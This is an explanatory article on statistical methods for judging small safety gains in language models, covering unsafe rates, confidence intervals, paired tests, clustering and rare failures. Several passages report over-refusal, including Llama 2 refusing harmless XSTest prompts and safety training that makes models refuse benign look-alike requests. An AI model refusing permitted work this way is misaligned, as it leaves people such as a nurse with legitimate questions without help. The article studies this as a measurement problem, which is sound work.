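# Measuring small safety gains in language models at equal capability

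## What a safety score counts and how a gain is expressed

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) gives a harmful response. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and researchers run them to find out whether a new training method works. The result is usually a percentage, and the reported improvement is often small, such as a new model being a few percent safer than the old one. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the percentage counts, how the author expresses the change, and whether something other than safety changed the number.

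In an invented example, a developer gives an old model and its replacement the same 1,000 prompts about dangerous subjects. The old model produces 40 unsafe responses and the new one produces 30.

### From prompts to a percentage

Both counts follow the same routine. Testers assemble prompts, fix the model's settings, collect the responses, have a judge label each one safe or unsafe, and average the labels. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large benchmark of this kind from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. Its official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. A panel of language models labels the responses, and people check a small share of the labels. The score is the fraction of responses judged unsafe.

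In symbols, if $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the model's response, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, then

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i).$$

The formula leaves out the test settings, which can change a score considerably. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) include among these settings the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the maximum response length. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one model under several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A one-point gain between two models therefore means little unless both were tested with the same settings and the same judge, since changing the judge can move a score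 by far more than one point.

The attack success rate, which is similar to the unsafe rate, is the share of attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour that the judge labels successful. Researchers use it mostly for prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety in several languages, defines it as an average over all queries, scoring 1 if the response fulfils the malicious intent and 0 if the model refuses. The definition doesn't cover muddled or off-topic responses that do neither, so in practice the judge has to choose a score for them.

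The unit of counting varies too. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, a common version of the rate counts requests and not responses: the tester may try each request many times, and a single success is enough. With a 1% chance per try, 90 independent tries succeed at least once about 60% of the time. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports its results in this form, with ten tries per prompt. Suppose every prompt in the invented case had the same chance of an unsafe response, 4% before and 3% after. Ten tries each would turn those rates into about 34% and 26%, and a gain of one point into a gain of seven. (Real prompts differ in difficulty, which would make both rates lower.)

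None of this shows whether the model is useful. As Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) observe in *XSTest*, a model that refused every prompt would avoid all harm but help nobody. Their test sets harmless prompts beside risky ones with similar wording. For example, refusing to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) adds to a model's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts it refuses, while explaining how to kill a person adds to its unsafe rate.

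The response rate is the share of prompts that the model answers in substance, so testers need a rule for classifying partial answers. *SafeConstellations* (2025) separates direct answers from direct refusals and from "indirect refusals", which offer alternatives without answering the question. Röttger and colleagues use a "partial refusal" class for responses that mix refusing and complying, such as one that declines and then answers anyway. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of model. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest under its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

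General capability is how well a model does at mathematics, programming, reading and other tasks where danger is not the issue. Testers measure it with separate test sets, and some combine the results into a single capability score for each model.

### The same ten responses in different forms

In the invented case the unsafe rate falls from 4% to 3%. Subtraction gives a fall of 1 percentage point. Dividing that fall by the starting rate gives a relative reduction of 25%. Counted from the other side, the safe rate rises from 96% to 97%, which a press release could call a 1% improvement. Statisticians often prefer odds, here the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, and they compare two sets of odds by their ratio:

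$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{30/970}{40/960} \approx 0.74.$$

The odds of an unsafe response have fallen by 26%. The odds of a safe one have risen by 35%, from 24 to 1 to about 32 to 1. If a claim that the new model is "x percent safer" doesn't state its base, x could therefore correctly be 1, 25, 26 or 35.

The starting rate matters just as much, because a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both 25% relative reductions.

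| Unsafe responses in 1,000 | Absolute fall | Relative reduction | Safe rate | Odds ratio | Prompts per unsafe response avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 → 300 | 10 points | 25% | 60% → 70% | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 → 30 | 1 point | 25% | 96% → 97% | 0.74 | 100 |
| 4 → 3 | 0.1 point | 25% | 99.6% → 99.7% | 0.75 | 1,000 |

Medicine has long experience with this problem. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example that matches the bottom row, in which mammography screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, or one death fewer among 1,000 women on the same data. Both statements are correct, but the relative one sounds much more impressive.

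Someone who wants to know how many unsafe responses a change will prevent needs the absolute difference. On a million prompts like those in the test, a fall of one percentage point prevents 10,000 unsafe responses, and a fall of a tenth of a point prevents 1,000. These counts don't apply to ordinary traffic, because benchmark prompts are far more dangerous on average.

The relative reduction shows how much of the remaining problem a method has removed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, says that it also tends to carry over better from one population to another, because the absolute difference depends on a starting risk that varies between populations. Something similar may hold between easy and hard sets of prompts, but this would need checking, because a method that removes the easy failures may not reduce the hard ones.

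The safe rate is how often a user can expect an acceptable response, but near 100% even large relative differences in failures change only its decimals. The odds ratio is used mainly in statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes, where it is convenient because counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones simply inverts it. When failures are rare, it nearly equals the ratio of the two unsafe rates, which is 0.75 in every row of the table. When the unsafe rate starts at 40%, however, the odds ratio is 0.64, and a reader who mistakes it for a ratio of rates will overestimate the gain.

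Grades can hide whether a result is based on an absolute rate or a ratio. AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, only for an absolute unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, while its other four grades depend on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference system. A model is Very Good if its ratio is 0.5 or below, and Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5. If the reference rate were 5%, the old and new models in the invented case would have ratios of 0.8 and 0.6, and both would be Good. If it were 7%, the ratios would be 0.57 and 0.43, and the same drop of ten unsafe responses would raise the new model's grade to Very Good.

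The remedy is to report both counts and both rates. For the invented case, one sentence is enough: "Unsafe responses fell from 40 of 1,000 prompts (4.0%) to 30 of 1,000 (3.0%), a fall of 1 percentage point, or 25%." Under CONSORT 2025, medical trials should similarly report the numbers in each group and both the absolute and the relative effect, because neither effect alone gives a complete picture. Few trials do so; *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% did. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests that the rate in each group plus either kind of effect is arguably enough. That seems right for the size of the effect, since a reader can work out the missing figure, but the reader also needs the counts to judge how much evidence lies behind the rates.

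Converting percentages to counts can also reveal oddities. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gives over-refusal rates of 1.33% for a base model and 1.86% for a modified one, both on 913 harmless prompts. The higher rate corresponds to 17 refusals, but the lower one corresponds to 12.1, which a single pass over the prompts cannot produce. There may be an innocent reason, such as an average over several runs or a few missing responses, but a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone.

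### Three rival explanations

A fall from 40 to 30 unsafe responses in 1,000, even when fully reported, may be due to chance rather than a safer model. Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in their scores: which prompts are sampled from an unlimited number of possible prompts, randomness in the model's responses, and mistakes by the judge. Small test sets increase the uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues find that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and on 100 prompts the difference between 4% and 3% is a single response. A significance test is needed to judge whether a difference of ten responses in 1,000 is enough evidence of an improvement.

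A lower response rate can produce the same fall. If a refusal never counts as unsafe, then

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \text{response rate} \times \text{conditional unsafe rate},$$

where the conditional unsafe rate is the share of answered prompts whose answer the judge labels unsafe. Say the old model answered 800 of the 1,000 prompts and the new one answers 600. Then 40 of 800 answers were unsafe before and 30 of 600 are unsafe now, which is 5% both times. The answers are no safer; there are just fewer of them.

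The 200 extra refusals are not a fault if they concern requests that nobody should fulfil, since the model is then doing what its developers trained it to do. But if they concern a nurse's questions about overdoses, the model has become less helpful in a way that the unsafe rate does not measure. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse harmful prompts more strongly can also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar.

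A reader cannot infer a model's over-refusal rate from its rate of compliance with harmful requests. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the two rates had a correlation of −0.032, which is practically none. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while for DeepSeek-R1-7B the rates were 0.26% and 29.71%. This compares different models, so it does not settle what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. It does mean that a claim about safety also needs a measurement on harmless prompts.

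The remaining alternative explanation for a fall in unsafe responses is a change in general capability, in either direction. A more capable model may recognise a disguised request that its predecessor missed. The fall is then real, but it came from general progress rather than a safety method, and presenting it as a safety achievement would be safetywashing. A less capable model may produce fewer unsafe responses because it fails to understand what the user wants. Ghosh and colleagues observed this in a pilot test of models that take both images and text, where some openly available systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the requests rather than recognised the danger in them. Training such a system to read images better could make it less safe.

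### What "holding capability fixed" can mean

Researchers who want to rule out this last explanation say they compare safety at equal capability, but they can mean quite different things by that.

In some papers, "equal capability" means that the same model was tested before and after a single change, such as an extra round of safety training. This removes most of the differences between different developers' models, including size and original training data. But the extra training may have made the model better or worse at mathematics, for example, so this design alone cannot establish that capability stayed the same.

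Others mean that they looked for a loss of capability and can rule out one large enough to matter. To do this, they must set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will treat as negligible, before they see the results. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the model's score on a general test falls from 80% to 79.6%. The observed loss is within the margin, but the claim holds only if the test was large enough to exclude a true loss of more than 1 point. Finding "no significant difference" on a small test is not enough to exclude such a loss. Even a large test of this kind can only rule out a loss, so capability could have risen and caused the safety gain. To exclude that too, the tester must also set a limit on gains.

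In a third usage, the models plainly differ in capability, and the researcher adjusts for the difference statistically. Usually the researcher plots safety scores against capability scores for many models, fits a line, and checks whether a given model is safer than the line predicts. Suppose that, across models, each extra point of capability goes with an unsafe rate 0.2 points lower, and that the new model in the invented case scores 5 points higher than the old one. The line then predicts a 1-point fall in the unsafe rate, which is the whole gain, so none of it can be credited to a safety method. If the new model scored only 2 points higher, the line would predict a fall of 0.4 points, leaving 0.6 points of the gain unaccounted for. These figures depend on which models the researcher plots and which tests go into the capability score, and the correlation does not establish causation.

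## Statistical tests of a small difference

Developers usually want to know how two models would compare on other prompts of the same kind as those in the test, so ten fewer unsafe responses in 1,000 could be luck in which prompts were chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the test prompts as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population. Several later papers build on Miller's formulas or dispute them. If a developer cares only about the 1,000 prompts tested, and each model always gives the same answers, the difference between 40 and 30 unsafe responses needs no statistical test.

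This assumption is convenient but false for safety tests, because people write the prompts deliberately, often in batches on one theme. At best, the calculation applies to other prompts that the same people might have written in the same way.

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical amount by which a measured rate would differ from the true one because of the particular prompts in the sample. For labels that are either safe or unsafe, an unsafe rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts has

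$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

In the invented case, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points for the old model and 0.54 for the new one. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2% for the old model and 1.9% to 4.1% for the new one. (Over many samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way should contain the true rate.) Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses with each score, while *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that error bars should show the 95% interval by default. A reader who doesn't know which one a chart shows can misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of two.

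If the two rates are all that is known, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{old}}^2 + SE_{\text{new}}^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0384 + 0.0291}{1000}} \approx 0.0082,$$

or 0.82 points. The observed gain of 1 point is 1.2 times that (z = 1.2). Two models with the same true rate would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, in about 22% of such tests, so the p-value is 0.22. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which here would take a z of 1.96. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. The new model could be slightly worse than the old one, or it could give fewer than half as many unsafe responses.

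### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The calculation above ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are difficult for almost any model and others for almost none, and a paired comparison removes much of this shared variation by working with the difference between the two labels on each prompt. If $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{Var}(s_{\text{old}}) + \text{Var}(s_{\text{new}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_{\text{old}}, s_{\text{new}})}{n}.$$

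The models usually tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the covariance positive and reduces the standard error of the difference (the square root of its variance) without requiring more data.

For yes-or-no labels the standard tool is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and uses only the prompts on which the two models' labels differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with 20 problems, of which a new method solves 8 that the old one missed and misses 1 that the old one solved. The 11 problems on which they agree drop out. If the methods were equally good, each of the 9 disagreements would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 has a probability of 20/512, or about 0.04. In general, with $f$ prompts fixed, $b$ newly failed and $f > b$,

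$$p = \frac{2}{2^{f+b}}\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{f+b}{k}.$$

In the invented case $f$ must exceed $b$ by 10, but the totals of 40 and 30 leave both numbers open.

| Fixed | Newly failed | Unsafe both times | Paired standard error | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.31 points | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 28 | 0.37 points | 0.013 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.63 points | 0.15 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.84 points | 0.28 |

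For example, with 12 prompts fixed and 2 newly failed, the sum is 1 + 14 + 91 = 106, and 2 × 106/16,384 is 0.013. The unsafe rate falls from 4% to 3% in every row, but the evidence ranges from strong to very weak. An outsider who knows only the two totals can't tell which row applies, so a developer who reports a small gain should also publish how many prompts were fixed and how many newly failed.

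A rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives some idea of which row to expect. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of a single model's score. For an unsafe rate of 4%, that implies about 38 disagreements in 1,000 prompts. This is close to the 25 to 15 split, so the p-value would be near 0.15. But the rule comes from tests of ability such as programming and mathematics, and two versions of one model may well agree more often than it predicts.

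Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for the paired test. In the invented case, the two models' intervals overlap heavily, from 2.8% to 4.1%, and they would overlap even in the rows where the paired result is significant. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against the same mistake in a comparison of programming set-ups. Each set-up's rate was uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, but the paired test could still clearly distinguish some of them.

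The choice among versions of McNemar's test matters less, except when a result is close to the significance threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common practice of using the exact formula for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation with a small correction for 25 or more. For the split of 25 to 15, both give a p-value of about 0.15. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five versions in simulations with 500 questions. False alarm rates were close to the intended 5%, and the exact version detected a real difference 76% of the time, against 79% for the less cautious versions. The simulated models scored between 50% and 90%, so the approximations might do worse with unsafe rates of 3 or 4%. The exact test is easy to compute and is the safer default.

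### Prompts that resemble one another

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. But safety tests often contain the same request in several wordings or languages, and a model that handles one badly will probably handle the others badly too. Ten wordings of one request therefore provide much less information than ten unrelated requests.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's correction works with the total score of each cluster instead of the scores of single prompts:

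$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}.$$

Here $D_c$ is the total score of cluster $c$ minus the total it would have if every prompt in it had the overall average score. In a safety test, the total score is the number of unsafe responses. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, high and low scores partly offset each other, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If scores within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. The same correction works for a paired comparison, with differences in place of scores.

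DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error by just 10%.

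When clusters have equal size $m$ and the correlation within them is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. Suppose the 1,000 invented prompts were 100 requests in 10 wordings each, and the old-to-new differences had a correlation of 0.3 within a request. The factor would be 3.7, and for the split of 12 to 2, the standard error would rise from 0.37 to 0.72 points. z would fall from 2.7 to 1.4, so the result would no longer be significant.

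Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same cluster matters when clusters are large. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The number of questions needed to distinguish one pair of neighbouring models in its ranking rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains, because of a within-subject correlation of 0.036.

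Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many sets of 100 mathematics problems and scoring a small model on each. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

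Recalculating the interval by resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as Miller's correction, raised coverage to 85%. This was still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu estimated the correlation from a separate set of questions and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics test. On a programming test, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the correlation's effect for a typical new one. A developer who has run the same safety test on several previous models may therefore already have the data for this correction.

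### Randomness in answers and in training

A language model can refuse a dangerous request once and comply with it the next time. Miller accordingly splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2],$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own probability of an unsafe response and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label when the prompt stays the same. Averaging $K$ answers per prompt divides the answer part by $K$ and leaves the prompt part as it was. In Miller's illustration the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

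The benefit of sampling several answers per prompt in a safety test depends on how the failures arise. If each of the 1,000 prompts had the same 4% chance of an unsafe response, all the noise would come from the answers, and ten answers to each prompt would be as informative as one answer to each of 10,000 prompts. If 40 prompts always failed and the other 960 never did, repeating them would add nothing. Real tests lie between these extremes. The analyst should average the answers to each prompt before computing the standard error, because treating 10,000 answers to 1,000 prompts as independent observations usually understates the error.

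Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero instead, so that the model nearly always gives the same answer. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into a certain success or a certain failure. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling can't reduce that variance.

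Wang provides data that Miller lacked on how large the two parts are in practice, and finds that the answer noise is typically larger than the prompt noise in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, the gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaged answers. Averaging may help less on safety tests, since a model that refuses most of the prompts every time has little answer noise to reduce.

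The same training method produces a somewhat different model when run with a different seed, the number that fixes chance choices during training, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. More prompts and more answers measure the same two models more precisely, but they don't show how much the results vary between seeds. They can therefore support the claim that one particular model is safer than another, but the claim that a training method makes models safer requires several models trained by each method.

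Suppose the invented gain came from comparing two training methods, with one model from each, and that retraining with a new seed typically moved the unsafe rate by 0.5 points. Seed variation alone would give the difference between the two models a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Combined with the paired error of 0.37 points for the 12-to-2 split, the total error would be 0.80 points, and z would drop from 2.7 to 1.25. Training five models with each method would bring the total error below 0.5 points.

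Wang lists training seeds among the sources of noise and notes that training can produce more noise than signal over a small number of steps. In one of his examples, two training runs start from the same model and are tested on 500 programming tasks. The gap between them had a z of 1.7 at a single point in training, and 3.5 once he averaged the results from five successive saved versions of each model. This averaging takes little compute, but it can't replace retraining, because each model's five versions come from one run and share its seed. Conversely, retraining a model many times and testing it on the same prompts each time measures the training noise but not the prompt noise.

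### How many prompts a one-point gain needs

Before running a test, a developer can work out how large it has to be. The power of a test is the probability that it will find a real difference of a given size, and 80% is the customary target. Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

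In this formula, $\delta$ is the true difference between models A and B, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between their underlying probabilities. The other two terms are the answer noise of each model divided by the number of answers per prompt. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the first bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85. Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed.

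In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions when $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and there is no answer noise. He therefore suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Assuming no answer noise is generous, though it fits multiple-choice tests where the tester can read off the model's probability for each option. With one sampled answer per question and the answer noise from his earlier illustration (1/6 per model), the same formula gives about 3,900.

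Solving the formula for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable effect of a test whose size is already fixed. For 198 questions and the same answer noise, Miller reports that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers this minimum from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Recomputing gives 13.3 and 7.6, so he seems to have truncated instead of rounding.) Even with ten answers per question, a test of that size has no realistic chance of detecting a one-point gain.

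For an unpaired comparison of 4% with 3%, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0384 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}300 \text{ prompts per model}.$$

If the true fall is 1 point, the hypothetical test with 1,000 prompts has only about 23% power in an unpaired comparison. An observed fall would have to be at least 1.6 points to be significant, so any significant fall would overstate the true one by at least 60%.

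Pairing helps more when the models disagree less often. If their labels differ on 4% of prompts, as in the split of 25 to 15, detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,100 prompts. If they differ on 1.4%, as in the split of 12 to 2, it takes about 1,100. Kotawala found a similar reduction on real data. Across 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, the number of questions required was typically 2.15 times as large under the unpaired calculation as under the paired one. Even with pairing, all seven comparisons between models within 2 points of each other had too few questions for 80% power. Kotawala mistakenly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, who states that his formula assumes a paired analysis.

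### Small samples and rates near zero

The intervals and z-values so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. For an unsafe rate, the approximation needs many failures as well as many prompts. With 3 unsafe responses in 100, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, even though a rate cannot be negative. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty.

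The problem comes from estimating the standard error from the observed rate. When a sample happens to contain few failures, the observed rate and the standard error are both too small, so the interval is centered too low and is also too narrow. If the true rate is 3% and the test has 100 prompts, about one sample in five contains at most one failure, and the intervals from those samples stop short of 3%. The nominal 95% intervals then contain the true rate only about 80% of the time.

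Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated a milder case of the problem, with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The paper recommends alternatives that take at most a few lines of code.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate from which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed from that possible rate instead of the observed one. The formula, with $z = 1.96$, is

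$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is often wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the failure rate before seeing data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, then after $k$ failures in $n$ prompts the updated distribution is Beta($1+k$, $1+n-k$), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

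| Method | 95% interval for 3 unsafe responses in 100 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 1.1% to 8.4% |

At 30 in 1,000 the choice hardly matters: the Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, against 1.9% to 4.1% for the normal approximation.

The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than the other, which is what most readers want to know and often think a p-value tells them. If one model gives 40 unsafe responses in 1,000 and the other gives 30, the probability that the second is safer is just under 90% when the results are analysed without pairing. This figure depends on the prior, and critics of Bayesian methods object that priors can be arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues answer that their prior favours no particular rate, and that their intervals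 generally performed at least as well as the normal intervals when they simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad. They recommend a paired Bayesian interval for two models tested on the same few prompts, because the usual paired formula also gave intervals that were too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the title of their paper suggests. Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and they accept that it works well with thousands. The two sides disagree about tests with tens or a few hundred questions. Miller applies the theorem to HumanEval, which has 164 problems, while Bowyer and colleagues see no reason to take the risk when an equally easy method works at every size. They also decline to name a safe minimum, since it would depend on the test. Wang favors Miller's direct calculation and reports that it agrees with established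 alternatives such as the sign test, but his data come from capability tests, where scores are seldom close to zero. Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case for safety tests, because a rate of 3% on a few hundred prompts means only a handful of failures.

### Many comparisons at once

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 tests of models that don't differ will give a false alarm. A developer who tests 12 types of hazard separately, with no real change in any of them, has a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent. These false results are about equally likely to show improvement or deterioration, but the developer is likely to publicize only the improvements.

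Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, illustrate how much correction for multiple comparisons can matter. They gave seven openly available models the same 250 prompts, written to get around the models' safeguards, and compared every pair. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly at the 5% level. They state that they applied no correction and describe the study as exploratory. Six of the 14 significant differences were between Mistral-7B, which had an attack success rate of 62.0%, and each of the other six models, whose rates ranged from 17.2% to 30.8%.

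The published rates are enough to apply the usual corrections. Bonferroni's method divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Nine pairs pass at that threshold. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold step by step, starting with the smallest p-value, and nine pairs pass again. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is looser. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5%, and 13 pairs pass. The comparison of Gemma2-9B (26.0%) with Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%), for example, has an uncorrected p-value of 0.04 and fails under all three methods.

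None of these counts is final. Niloy and Rahaman used tests for independent samples although every model received the same prompts, so a paired analysis could distinguish some models more clearly. However, the prompts come in five families of 50, and similarity among prompts in a family could make the evidence weaker than it looks. Significance tests also assume that the labels are correct, so they don't account for any mistakes by the judge.

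The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Researchers who name two models in advance and claim only that one is safer than the other need no correction for the 20 other possible pairs, but they do need one if they look through all 21 pairs and report the most striking difference. Stricter thresholds also require larger tests. Bonferroni's method roughly doubles the number of questions needed for Kotawala's 40 comparisons. For a developer with one safety gain to report, the easiest protection against a chance finding is to fix the main comparison before the test and label everything else as exploratory.

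Testing the same comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. A tester who keeps adding prompts and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 will get a false alarm rate far above 5%. Some methods stay valid under continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they too roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

### Significant differences and differences that matter

A small p-value is evidence that the unsafe rate fell, but it doesn't measure how far, because it depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the fall. Without pairing, a fall from 4.0% to 3.8% is significant with 100,000 prompts per model (z = 2.3), but a fall five times as large is not significant with 1,000.

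A test can give a significant result even when it is too small to detect such a difference reliably. Kotawala measures this with a resolution ratio, the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed for 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models were 0.46 points apart. The usual version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, but the resolution ratio was about one half. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would have roughly an even chance of missing it. In the invented case, the split of 12 to 2 gives a ratio of 0.92, just below the 1 needed for 80% power, despite a p-value of 0.013. The ratio is only another way of writing z, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it makes a borderline result easier to recognize.

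The developer should also decide, before seeing the results, how large a gain must be to matter. A non-inferiority test likewise requires choosing in advance the largest acceptable loss of capability. Suppose a new round of safety training is worthwhile only if it lowers the unsafe rate by at least half a point. For the split of 12 to 2, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. That excludes zero, so the new model is very probably safer on prompts like these, but the gain may still be less than half a point. For the split of 25 to 15, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, which includes both a slight deterioration and a gain of more than half a point, so the result should not be reported as either "no difference" or an improvement.

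The unsafe rate also counts every failure equally. The 12 fixed prompts might involve insults, while the 2 newly failed ones might involve instructions for a weapon. A statistical test can't determine whether that change is an improvement, but with only 14 prompts to compare, someone can read the responses.

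## Statistical limits when failures are rare

A safer model fails less often on a test of fixed size, which makes further progress harder to measure. Suppose a third version of the model in the invented case answers the same 1,000 prompts with no unsafe responses. The developer could correctly report a 100% relative reduction in observed failures, but the model may still fail on the next prompt.

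### What a clean result rules out

If every prompt has the same probability $p$ of an unsafe response and the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it when they read of no complications among more than 30 patients.

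AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one unsafe response in 174. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 0.71%, because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. For the 1,000 invented prompts, the bound is 0.3%, so a million similar prompts could produce 3,000 unsafe responses.

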